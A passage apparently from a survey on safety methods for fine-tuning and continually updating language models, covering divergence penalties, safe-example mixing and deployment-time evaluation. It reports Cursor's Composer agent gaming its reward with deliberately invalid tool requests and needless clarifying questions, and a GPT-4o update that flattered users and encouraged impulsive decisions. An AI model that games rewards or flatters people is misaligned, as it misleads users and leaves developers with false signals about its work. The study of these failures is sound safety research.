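| Divergence penalty | 2.2% | 48.2% | 0.0–1.0% |
| 5% selected safe examples | 0.8% | 37.1% | 32.5–38.5% |

The penalty prevented over 90% of the misaligned answers, but it also stopped the model from learning the swapped symbols at all. The cap on the parcel robot's fast trips had the same drawback. The drawback depends on the task, since the penalty did not hinder the model in learning to answer questions in Faroese. Mixing in safe examples worked better here. Kaczér and colleagues chose examples that were much more predictable to an aligned model than to deliberately misaligned models, which targets bad behaviour instead of change in general. They also cite a finding that misalignment spreads after very little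 training without the penalty, so a developer can't safely drop it in later updates.

Developers can also change where or when the penalty applies. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) measures divergence only on safety-related prompts, which leaves the model freer to change on the new task. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) studies using a penalty that weakens over time to stop models from picking up unwanted traits from training data.

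### Updating models from live use

Safety tests usually treat a model as fixed at release. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues criticise this practice in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* adds that after six months, a model that learns continuously will have different weights from the ones its developers evaluated. Developers can reduce this problem by collecting feedback from live use, training a separate version on it and testing that version before release.

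Cursor does this with its coding agent, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that can release a new version every five hours. Each cycle turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and tests it for serious regressions. In live comparisons, 2.28% more of the agent's edits stayed in users' code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

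Composer also learned to exploit its reward. Training originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a file reader, so it learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. Composer then learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor saw in its monitoring that Composer was making fewer edits, and changed the reward.

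A divergence penalty would give little protection against the second problem. Clarifying questions are normal behaviour, and if 10% of the reference's responses include one, raising that to 50% requires a divergence of only 0.5. The penalty works best against responses that the reference almost never produces.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

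The update did well on standard evaluations, and users in a small live trial seemed to like it. But the trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to please people too much. OpenAI had no release test for flattery at the time. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the evaluation and trial results were good. Three days after the rollout finished, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.
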